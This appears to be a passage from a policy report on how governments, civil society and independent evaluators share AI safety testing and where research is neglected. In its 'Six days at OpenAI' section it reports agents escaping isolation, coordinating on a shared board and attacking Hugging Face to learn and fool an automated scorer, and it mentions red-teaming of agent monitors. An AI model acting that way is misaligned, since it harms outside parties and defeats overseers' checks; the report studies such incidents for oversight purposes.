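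Specialisation works least well for dangers that every government has to deal with itself. If Britain tested all models for their ability to help people make biological weapons, Canada could save money by using the British results. But Canadian officials might need to know about a disease or a laboratory that the British test did not cover. They would also have no results of their own to use if Britain lost access to a model or made a mistake.

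Countries can keep much of the saving without taking that risk. One institute could lead on each subject and run most of the tests, while a second repeated a small sample with its own software. The Network came close to this in its second exercise, when Singapore tested all ten languages and Japan and Australia each repeated one. The repeat runs used the same settings in a slightly different computing environment, so they were a weaker check than the separate programs used in the pilot. Japan and Australia could have learned more from the same amount of work by using a different AI judge or scoring program.

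### Sharing with a regulator

The European Union's AI Office specialises in regulation, which makes exchange with UK AISI harder, but the two can work together on methods. In the cyberattack exercise, they ran the same open models without needing to reveal any company's secrets. Good test records also help both, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies' evaluations to be reproducible.

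Confidential findings are harder to share. If UK AISI passed on an engineer's private warning that a safeguard fails in Polish, the EU AI Office could investigate and eventually fine the company. That might protect people in Poland, but engineers might then stop giving such warnings, and UK AISI could lose more information than the AI Office gained.

It would also be awkward for the AI Office to share information with Britain. The law may have required a company to give the AI Office documents, and the company could reasonably object if those documents reached a foreign government that also works with intelligence agencies. The AI Office would need legal authority to share them and a promise from Britain about how it would use them. The same problem could arise inside the Network whenever a discussion moves from methods to a particular company's model, since the AI Office takes part alongside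 institutes with no power to regulate.

The companies could remove part of the obstacle by agreeing to some sharing before a test begins. For example, they could let UK AISI tell the AI Office what type of weakness it had found, once the company had time to fix it. The AI Office could then run its own test. This would repeat some of the British work, but it would give the regulator evidence it had gathered itself and check whether the company's fix had worked.

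## The role of civil society and independent evaluators

People outside government and the AI companies contribute to safety research in two different roles. Some groups collect evidence of harm and tell officials what the public wants them to study. Non-profit evaluators test models and examine companies' safety practices themselves. A housing charity and a machine-learning laboratory need different things from a public institute, so a government that treats both as "civil society" will probably serve one of them badly.

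### What each group can do

Suppose a housing charity hears from tenants whom a landlord's screening software has wrongly rejected. An institute that tests models in its own laboratory would never meet those tenants. The charity can also keep raising the subject after ministers lose interest, as British ministers did with bias in 2025. But it usually can't find out which model the software uses, or whether the model or the landlord's settings caused the error. Because the people who complain aren't a random sample, the charity can show that a harm happens but rarely how often.

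Independent evaluators can criticise a company's safety claims publicly. The best known is Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that covered the automation of AI research, and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. A government institute could write a similar review but might show it only to the company.

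Evaluators have no legal right to enter a company and no access to the government's classified knowledge of weapons. They also have to protect whatever a company gives them. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive.

Funding constrains METR less than it used to. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments, roughly seven times CAISI's annual budget, although donors may spread the payments over several years.

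### What participants asked of the American institute

On 13 September 2024, a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study invited academics and civil society leaders to advise the leadership and staff of the US AI Safety Institute. The 15 organisations on the attendance list included the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Mozilla Foundation and South Africa's Equiano Institute. Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) summarises their requests. The table lists some of these requests alongside later events.

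| What participants wanted | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Attention to harms from current uses of AI, such as bias and failures in the water supply | The institute became CAISI in June 2025 and concentrated on security risks |
| Information on how developers used test results | CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of models in June 2026 |
| Help from linguists and anthropologists, especially in neglected languages | The International Network tested models in ten languages, and native speakers checked the translations |
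| Clearer aims for the International Network | The Network narrowed its work to the science of evaluation in late 2025 |
| Templates and a database for reports of harm | The government told developers in October 2026 to report security incidents, which is a much narrower idea |

The language tests most closely match what participants requested, but the session may not have caused them. Singapore led the tests, and the Network had many other reasons to look beyond English. After the change of administration, American policy moved away from the two requests that mattered most to outside researchers, which were to cover a broader range of harms and to make results more open. Participants could object in public, but they had no further part in the decision after the single meeting.

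They also suggested that governments pay or otherwise reward civil society groups for responding to consultations. A company can send policy staff to a day of meetings, but a small charity that helps tenants may have to suspend that work to attend.

### The American consortium

The American institute's consortium was the permanent way for outside organizations to take part in its work. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) notice invited companies, universities, non-profits and other government agencies to send letters describing the expertise, data or models they could contribute. NIST chose from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Members then signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research with a federal laboratory.

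NIST had received over 600 letters by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), and the consortium grew to more than 280 members, including METR and many companies. A presentation by NIST (2024) lists five working groups, on generative AI risk management, synthetic content, capability testing, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and safety and security.

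It is hard to tell what these groups produced. The 2023 notice promised "open and transparent" work, but the journalist Todd Feathers had to file a freedom-of-information request for the consortium's agendas and minutes (*AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes a December 2024 gathering at which members discussed their progress and the next year's priorities, so FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* slightly overstates the case in saying that NIST had not made public any records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Still, outsiders can't easily tell which NIST guidelines the members influenced.

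In May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and widened its purpose to include promoting American AI. It now has six task groups. One drafts standards for testing AI systems, and another writes templates for documenting models and data. A third develops ways to assess AI's risks and impacts, and a fourth ranks the open questions in evaluation science. A fifth, which NIST restarted, works on chemical and biological security. The remaining work on bias is mainly in the sixth group, which works with IARPA, a research funder for the intelligence agencies, to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts. This research is useful, but it won't do much for people such as tenants rejected because of bias.

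NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* say the agency expected work to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that little was happening before then. Only organisations can join, and they must name everyone who will take part, even informally. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* explains that NIST can form separate groups for national-security research and choose their members at its sole discretion.

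Members may describe the consortium in public only by using a fixed paragraph written by NIST, and NIST asks them to submit drafts of opinion articles for clearance. This request presumably covers only articles about the consortium, but a campaign group that joins to influence NIST still gives up some of its freedom to criticise NIST, and public criticism may be its most effective tool.

### Being consulted and having a say

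Officials consult a group when they ask what it would like them to study. The group has a say only if it can also change the research agenda against officials' wishes, or at least make them explain a refusal. The listening session was plainly consultation. Consortium members do more, since they take part in the research, but NIST decides which task groups exist. The group that ranks open questions in evaluation comes closest to having a say, if NIST acts on its ranking.

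CIFAR's advisory council in Canada has a say because it helps score proposals. But its members come mostly from AI institutes and universities, so it doesn't necessarily give a say to the people whom AI systems harm.

Governments have good reasons not to let outsiders set the agenda. Unlike ministers, who answer to voters, campaign groups answer to their members and donors. The number of participants is also a problem, since giving each of 280 consortium members five minutes to speak would take more than 23 hours.

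An institute has cheaper options. It could publish the requests it receives, with a short answer to each. It could also let an outside panel choose how to spend a small part of its research budget. One per cent of UK AISI's annual budget is about £660,000, enough to fund one project larger than the Alignment Project's average grant.

### Testing models apart from their use

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how data and AI affect society, criticised the institutes' approach in 2024. It argued that testing a model apart from its use misses harms that arise in context, and that relying on companies to grant access voluntarily favours their interests.

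Suppose a model answers 98% of medical test questions correctly. In one hospital, a doctor checks every answer, while in another, tired staff copy the answers straight into patients' records. The model will hurt more people in the second hospital, even though its test score is the same. One participant in the American listening session similarly said that safety is a property of how a model interacts with people and its surroundings, not of the model itself.

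The second criticism is that a company can steer testers away from whatever would embarrass it if it can choose which model to provide, when, and for how long. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) describes a related fear of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the public body that oversees it.

The case for a narrow remit rests mostly on expertise and staffing. Iyer, summarising Araujo and colleagues, notes that the institutes are not a "catch-all" for every problem in governing AI. A hospital regulator already knows how nurses work, and an institute of a hundred people couldn't learn as much about every industry. Testing the underlying model can also catch a fault once, before it spreads to hundreds of products.

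Government's advantage in testing for weapons is a much better reason for this division than the one the American government gave. According to Knowledge Hub Media, Lutnick said that CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But bias in tenant screening is also easy enough to demonstrate, arguably easier than an AI-assisted biological attack, so demonstrability can't be what distinguishes the two kinds of risk.

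The first criticism is therefore strong for medical advice and bias, where the harm depends on who uses the model and how, but weaker for a working anthrax recipe, which is dangerous almost wherever it appears. A narrow remit makes sense for harms like the recipe, as long as someone else has the money and access to study the harms that depend on use.

UK AISI has since begun to do some of what its critics wanted. Its societal research and systemic safety grants cover more of the settings in which people use AI, but since it was renamed in 2025, its work has left out bias, one of the harms that critics most wanted it to look for in those settings.

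The new name also drew criticism from Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. She welcomed the prospect of more attention to military uses of AI, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear unsafe systems for defence work, and said that evaluation must be insulated from industry partnerships. Access to models remains voluntary despite the new name and the societal research.

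### How evaluators share the testing

Testing is roughly divided between governments and independent evaluators, though no public document sets out the division. Governments concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, where they have secret knowledge, while METR concentrates on what AI agents can do by themselves and whether a company would notice if its agents misbehaved. In 2026, for example, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Later that year, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

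Independent evaluators can also fill in when a government loses access to a model. METR, an American non-profit, evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. UK AISI may have had to wait for access. METR could only partly substitute for UK AISI, however, because it couldn't check the model's answers against classified knowledge.

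Evaluators share some of what they learn directly with governments. METR commented on two of NIST's draft guidelines in 2024, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026. The Senate wanted to hear about a case METR had investigated itself.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published what they learned as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

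About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to post on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it into passing them on impossible tasks.

The investigators agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July. They would answer seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already proposed for such cases, and OpenAI added the seventh. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation would cover. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, covering the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

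OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. That search could easily have missed agents that behaved badly in other ways. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. This example shows how a second team can help, since readers would otherwise have had to trust OpenAI that the records were complete.

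The investigators spoke to nine researchers at some length, but they couldn't use the unreleased model that about 95% of the agents ran on. They had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Wijk and colleagues admit that the model made errors, that its analysis was often biased towards the agent it was reading about, and that it could have misled them without their noticing. The risk of shared errors was unusually direct because about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. A model from another developer could have repeated part of the analysis if OpenAI had been willing to share its transcripts with a competitor's system.

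OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it provided free use of its model, worth about $400,000 by the investigators' estimate. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators say there was only one important redaction they couldn't fully describe, which concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the unreleased model.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators also worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in writing and editing the report. They stood by their findings, but an evaluator that relies on developers for its next invitation is in much the same position as an institute that relies on them for access to its next model.

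### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that included independent evaluation but no details of how it should work.

The companies chose the evaluators. Anthropic started with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and added METR in October. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. The table compares some of the terms with those of the August investigation.

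| Assessment | What evaluators can see | Limits on what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | Board messages, about 1,300 transcripts, and some staff | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Internal tools and systems much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | No prior approval, but Anthropic can redact certain categories, such as customer data |
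| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and staff whom OpenAI selects | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic's terms for METR are the best of these arrangements. Six METR employees received company hardware and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can follow a question from one internal document to the next, whereas evaluators without this access have to know what to ask for.

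OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve team members and choose which staff they speak to. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is a serious omission, because a company can have good tests and still ignore them when a launch date is close, and outside tests of a model wouldn't reveal this. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, is about third-party assessment of these company practices.

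According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, helping them find faults during training. This may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an independent check.

Funding for evaluators also varies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds Faculty's work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says that evaluators should not hold shares in the developer or receive funding from it, and that Anthropic will sort them into three tiers with different access and publication rights. Faculty could hardly meet the funding condition,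 which therefore probably doesn't apply to every tier. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to it.

A company can make an evaluator's conclusions hard to check even if it doesn't change them. In November, in a review separate from the embedded evaluations, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the company had "redacted a lot" because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern about helping others go faster is fair, but a public institute with secure offices could read the full version and say whether it supports METR's conclusion.

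The companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that one proposal under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another company at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but there are few good evaluators, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the rule applied to whole organisations, one of the companies would lose METR. If it applied only to individuals, METR could keep separate teams and still compare their general methods.

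Evaluators' access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, their former colleagues may now hesitate to mention a problem that an evaluator hasn't asked about.

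A public body could remove some of these conflicts without doing the testing itself. Companies could pay into a shared fund, and the public body could choose an evaluator for each company and set the same publication rules for all of them. An evaluator would then risk less by writing a critical report. But the public body would also need some independence, which CAISI lacked in late 2026.

### Protecting outside testers and sharing what they find

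Embedded evaluators have contracts, but people who test a public chatbot without an invitation, such as the Italian academics who used poetry to get round a model's safeguards, are in a weaker position. Trying to get dangerous answers may break the company's terms of use, so a tester could lose an account or even be sued. A cautious university lawyer might stop the research before it begins.

The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish testers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. The rules could require testers to leave other people's data alone, stop once they have shown that a flaw exists, and give the company time to fix it. The company would have to promise not to close testers' accounts as well as not to sue them. A company's promise can't bind prosecutors, which is a reason to put some protection into law. The main difficulty is telling good faith from bad,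 since a criminal who gets caught can claim to be doing research. Registering projects in advance would help, but it would exclude people who find a flaw by accident.

Embedded evaluators also need protection, because a company can punish them by not renewing their access. In their public letter, the evaluators ask for protection from retaliation, independent control of findings and broad access. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed it.

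Protection encourages people to report flaws, but the reports also have to reach everyone who needs them. If a tester finds that a model gives dangerous advice when a user writes in Kiswahili, the model's developer needs to know. So do the firms that have built health apps on the model, and other developers whose models may have the same fault. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets its members warn each other, but a health app's maker is unlikely to be a member.

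Participants in the 2024 listening session suggested a standard template for reports of harm and a database that independent researchers could analyse. If every report includes the model, its version, the date and what the user was trying to do, researchers can tell whether 50 complaints describe one fault or 50 different ones. Repeated reports of the same fault are useful because they show how common it is.

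However, reports of harm and reports of flaws need different handling. A tenant's account of a wrongful rejection can go into a public database once someone removes the personal details, but a working method of bypassing a safeguard can't be published, at least until the company fixes the flaw. One organisation could receive both kinds of report, pass urgent flaws to every affected developer, and publish the rest. Housing charities and model testers would then also have a reason to read each other's evidence, since an evaluator could use a cluster of tenants' complaints to work out which fault to look for.

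## How much overlap there is, and which questions are neglected

Governments, companies, universities and charities have no shared register of AI safety projects, so researchers have to estimate overlap from what each publishes. They can sort papers into topics, add up grants, ask experts, or compare the tests that different groups use. These methods are better at finding neglected topics than duplication. A count can show that one topic has three papers and another has 30, but not whether any two of the 30 describe the same work for the same users.

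### Counting papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It was written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, to help funders avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. Each paper went into one of 11 categories. Improving the use of human feedback in training had 31 papers, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) had 19, and safety evaluations had nine. "Model organisms", simple AI systems that researchers deliberately build to misbehave so that they can study the problem, had one. There were none in the categories for the risks of AI systems interacting with each other and for ways to control a model that its developer can't trust.

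Delaney and colleagues also considered how much each kind of research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. They expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design (building systems that developers have strong theoretical reasons to think are safe).

The count left out the companies' unpublished research and missed some of their published research. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, commenting on Stein-Perlman's (2024) *IAPS*, a forum post about the study, said that the study had missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability work. A co-author of the study replied that the search found a paper only if the company's website linked to it or its title contained certain words. The same rules excluded a set of tests that DeepMind had published for cooperation between AI agents, so the count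 of zero for interactions between AI systems was too low.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, added Meta and Microsoft to the three companies and compared them with six American universities. They used a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They split credit for joint papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper. They then searched titles and abstracts for risky settings, such as medicine and finance, and for problems such as misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI (67 of 1,527) and 6% of the universities' (217 of 3,578) matched.

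Keyword searches like this are easy to run but imprecise. The medical terms included "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search could miss a study of patients who use chatbots at home. The word "financial" also matches papers that have nothing to do with safety, and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) is a peer-reviewed version of the study that uses the same sample, so it isn't a second piece of evidence.

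*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. In 2025, over 2,000 of about 18,000 papers concerned AI safety, but only ten concerned harm to users' thinking or mental health. The search found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, in which people lose an ability because they leave the work to AI. These figures show what AI researchers neglect, but psychologists and doctors mostly publish elsewhere and may be studying these harms more.

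*Whose Safety?* (2026) covers more papers, 69,290 from ten venues, but only 2.5% of them come from venues devoted to ethics and society. If half of the papers from those venues discussed a certain harm and only 1% of the rest did, the overall share would be about 2%, which would hide a community working on the subject. *Whose Safety?* avoids this problem by also measuring the shares for each venue.

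### Grants, expert surveys and test suites

A funder who looks only at company papers can greatly underestimate how well funded a subject is, because some of the work is supported by grants. Delaney and colleagues found only two company papers on safety by design, but they also noted that the British agency ARIA was spending £59 million on a programme of this kind.

Grant totals leave out research by in-house staff at UK AISI or Anthropic, who don't need grants. The totals can also include the same money twice. For example, OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project would appear both in a list of OpenAI's grants and in the project's own total.

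Surveys can cover topics on which nobody has published or won a grant yet. For *Expert Survey*, a later IAPS project, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical research topics, and 53 took part. For each topic they knew, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each topic's two average ratings to get a score out of 25.

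Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models get larger scored highest, at 21.25, followed by tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, at 20.22. But only three people rated the importance of the top topic, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its score would have fallen to 18.4 and it would have come sixth. The average topic received about five assessments, and 29 topics received too few to be ranked. O'Brien and colleagues say that the results give only a rough direction.

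The choice of participants may also have affected the ranking. Most invitations went to people who had written important papers on the listed topics, and they probably think their own topics matter. Only one person who answered the background questions worked mainly for a government, so the survey could hardly reflect what governments do in secret. It also left out research on governance and social effects, so we can't infer what these experts think of a topic like deskilling from its low profile.

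The remaining method compares the tests themselves. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, for AI safety. Only seven are in its "popular" tier, 165 are only in English, and 137 have code that seems to be unmaintained. Researchers may be building new tests when they could repair old ones, although two benchmarks on the same subject can still test different things. A catalogue of published benchmarks also leaves out institutes' private tests, which are the ones two governments could most easily duplicate without knowing it.

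Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which lists research agendas, has a similar limit. It uses only public information and says that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". A larger sample would not fix this for any of the four methods, because the missing projects are not on any public list.

### Where the findings agree

In both paper counts, company research concentrates on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Human feedback and safety evaluations were the subjects of half the papers in Delaney and colleagues' sample. Strauss and colleagues found the same emphasis, but they took some of their Anthropic and OpenAI papers from the earlier study's dataset and may have inherited its omissions. The agreement between the two counts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate searches would be.

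IAPS's 2024 count also found no company papers on interactions between AI systems, and every topic in that category ranked in the top 30 in its 2025 survey of experts. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests that the experts were right to worry. Researchers may have moved into the subject after 2025, so it may no longer be neglected.

The percentages are much harder to compare. Delaney and colleagues report that 4% of papers concern power-seeking by AI systems, which is three of 80 safety papers. Strauss and colleagues also report 4% for risky uses, but that is 67 of 1,527 papers on generative AI, many of which aren't about safety. A funder therefore couldn't tell from these two figures which subject needs more money.

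Studies that categorize research differently can even reach opposite conclusions. Strauss and colleagues include hallucinations, false statements that models present as fact, among the neglected subjects. Chalkidis and Søgaard find that "information hazards", a category mostly about factual accuracy, is one of the two most popular safety subjects. Both findings could be right, because Strauss and colleagues searched for a few specific terms in papers from 11 institutions, while Chalkidis and Søgaard used a broader category and included everyone who published at the conferences.

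Some disagreement arises because a paper count measures current effort, while survey respondents judged what extra money would achieve. They ranked tests for weapons and cyberattacks near the top, although companies, governments and non-profits already run such tests. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that this work is still underfunded, which is possible. But only three or four people rated each of these topics, which is weak evidence for moving money from a subject with no teams to one with many.

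Replication may be rare even in busy subjects. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small, and even if a quarter of all alignment papers cited such a check, about 6% of random samples of ten would include no paper that did. Papers also can't cite replications done after they were published. The full study will cover at least 30 papers and should give a better estimate.

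Counts can also depend on what other authors choose to cite. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that researchers have too little incentive to work on defending AI systems rather than attacking them. Its evidence comes from papers cited in 37 reviews of the field. If review writers find attacks more interesting, they will cite more papers about them, and the imbalance will look larger than it is.

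### Three testers and one model

Looking at one model shows more clearly than these counts how the work of several testers fits together. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, the table compares some of the company's own tests with those of UK AISI and METR.

| Tester and question | Access | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: how good is the model at hacking? | Full, as the developer | Hacking tasks, including tests on the Firefox browser | It found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself |
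| Anthropic: could it make two years of AI progress happen in one? | Full, as the developer | Long tasks, a staff survey and the trend in models' abilities | No, but Anthropic was less confident than for any earlier model |
| UK AISI: can it carry out a cyberattack from start to finish? | A version older than the one it tested in May | Separate hacking challenges and simulated networks | It solved 73% of expert challenges and finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts |
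| METR: how long a task can it complete half the time? | An early version, for a limited time in March | Software tasks that METR times by how long human experts take | At least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours |

The details come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

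Anthropic's and UK AISI's work overlapped because both tested how well the model could hack, though they used different tasks and reported to different people. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) called UK AISI's work an independent analysis that backed up Anthropic's claims. This is fair for the general claim that the model is unusually good at hacking, but UK AISI's test was a partial check rather than a replication. Anthropic also claimed that the model could attack real, widely used software, whereas UK AISI used simulated networks without active defenders and said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

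Anthropic's and METR's work overlapped more loosely. A model that can finish long software tasks by itself could speed up AI research, so METR's result is relevant to Anthropic's question about the pace of progress. But it can't settle that question, because research also involves choosing what to study and judging whether an unexpected result is real.

UK AISI and METR overlapped least. UK AISI found a 30% success rate on one hacking exercise, a 20-hour attack. METR used a large set of software tasks to estimate that the model would succeed half the time at tasks of at least 16 hours. Because the tasks differ, neither result is a check on the other, even though the two look consistent.

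The testers may not have had the same model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners. METR tested an early version, so its figure may understate what the partners' version could do. Results also depend on how much computing the testers use. UK AISI let the model process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt on the simulated networks, and its performance was still improving at that limit. An institute with a smaller computing budget could report weaker results for the same model because it stopped sooner.

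*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested a newer version in May. The newer version finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulated attack, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten. This is the closest of these comparisons to a replication, because the same institute repeated the same test, but the model had changed. The rise from three successes to six on the 32-step attack is weak evidence of improvement, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally good.

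None of the three pairs involved duplication. But Anthropic also gave the model to other outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. If an American agency ran a simulated attack much like UK AISI's, the two governments may have duplicated some work. Anthropic would be well placed to notice the overlap, but it has little reason to object to a second free test.

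### The missing figure for cost

No published study has measured how much time and money AI safety research loses to duplication. Paper counts don't show how many hours each team spent, and institutes don't publish the cost of individual tests. Even with those figures, researchers would have to work out what the second team would otherwise have done and whether its results changed anyone's decision.

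Suppose repeating a test costs £50,000 and has a 5% chance of revealing an error that would otherwise cause £2 million of damage. The repeat is worth £100,000 on average, twice what it costs. Yet 19 times out of 20 it will find nothing, and an auditor looking at one of those cases would probably call it waste. The joint maths test of 2024 exposed a scoring fault, but it would have looked like waste too if it had not.

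In a small study, institute staff could record the hours they spent on each test, whether they knew of a similar test elsewhere, and whether the result changed anything. After a year, someone with access to two institutes' records could estimate how much work they had duplicated. Until someone does this, any claim about how much effort the field wastes on duplication is a guess.

### Harms that appear only after release

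The best-documented gap is in research on harms that develop over months or years of AI use. Strauss and colleagues found only 16 academic and six company papers on behavioural risks, a category that includes persuasion and addictive design. None of them covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists "downstream impact assessment" as a subject, but listing it doesn't make anyone responsible for the research.

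Lack of data is the main obstacle to finding out how common these harms are. Suppose a chatbot makes one user in 1,000 seriously dependent on it. A university study of 500 volunteers would have a 61% chance of including no affected users, while a company with ten million users would have about 10,000 cases in its records. More money would let the university recruit more people, but access to the company's data would help much more.

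The companies study these records, but outsiders rarely see them. Anthropic's Clio tool analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy. Strauss and colleagues point out that it covers people who use Anthropic's own app, not those who reach the model through another business's product. They also argue that companies have good commercial reasons not to publish evidence of harm, because it could help people sue them.

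Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders different levels of access. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The plan is sensible, but protecting privacy would be difficult. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a researcher, and removing their names may not hide who they are. One proposed protection, differential privacy, adds random noise so that no single person has much effect on the results. It works well for common patterns but can hide the rare cases that a safety researcher is looking for.

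Studying deskilling requires a different kind of evidence. A company's records might show that a doctor asks a chatbot about every scan, but not whether the doctor can still read one without help. To find out, researchers would have to test doctors without AI, then repeat the test after a year or two. Time, money and prestige are bigger obstacles to such studies than access to company data. A young AI researcher can publish several papers on benchmarks in the time that one of these studies takes.

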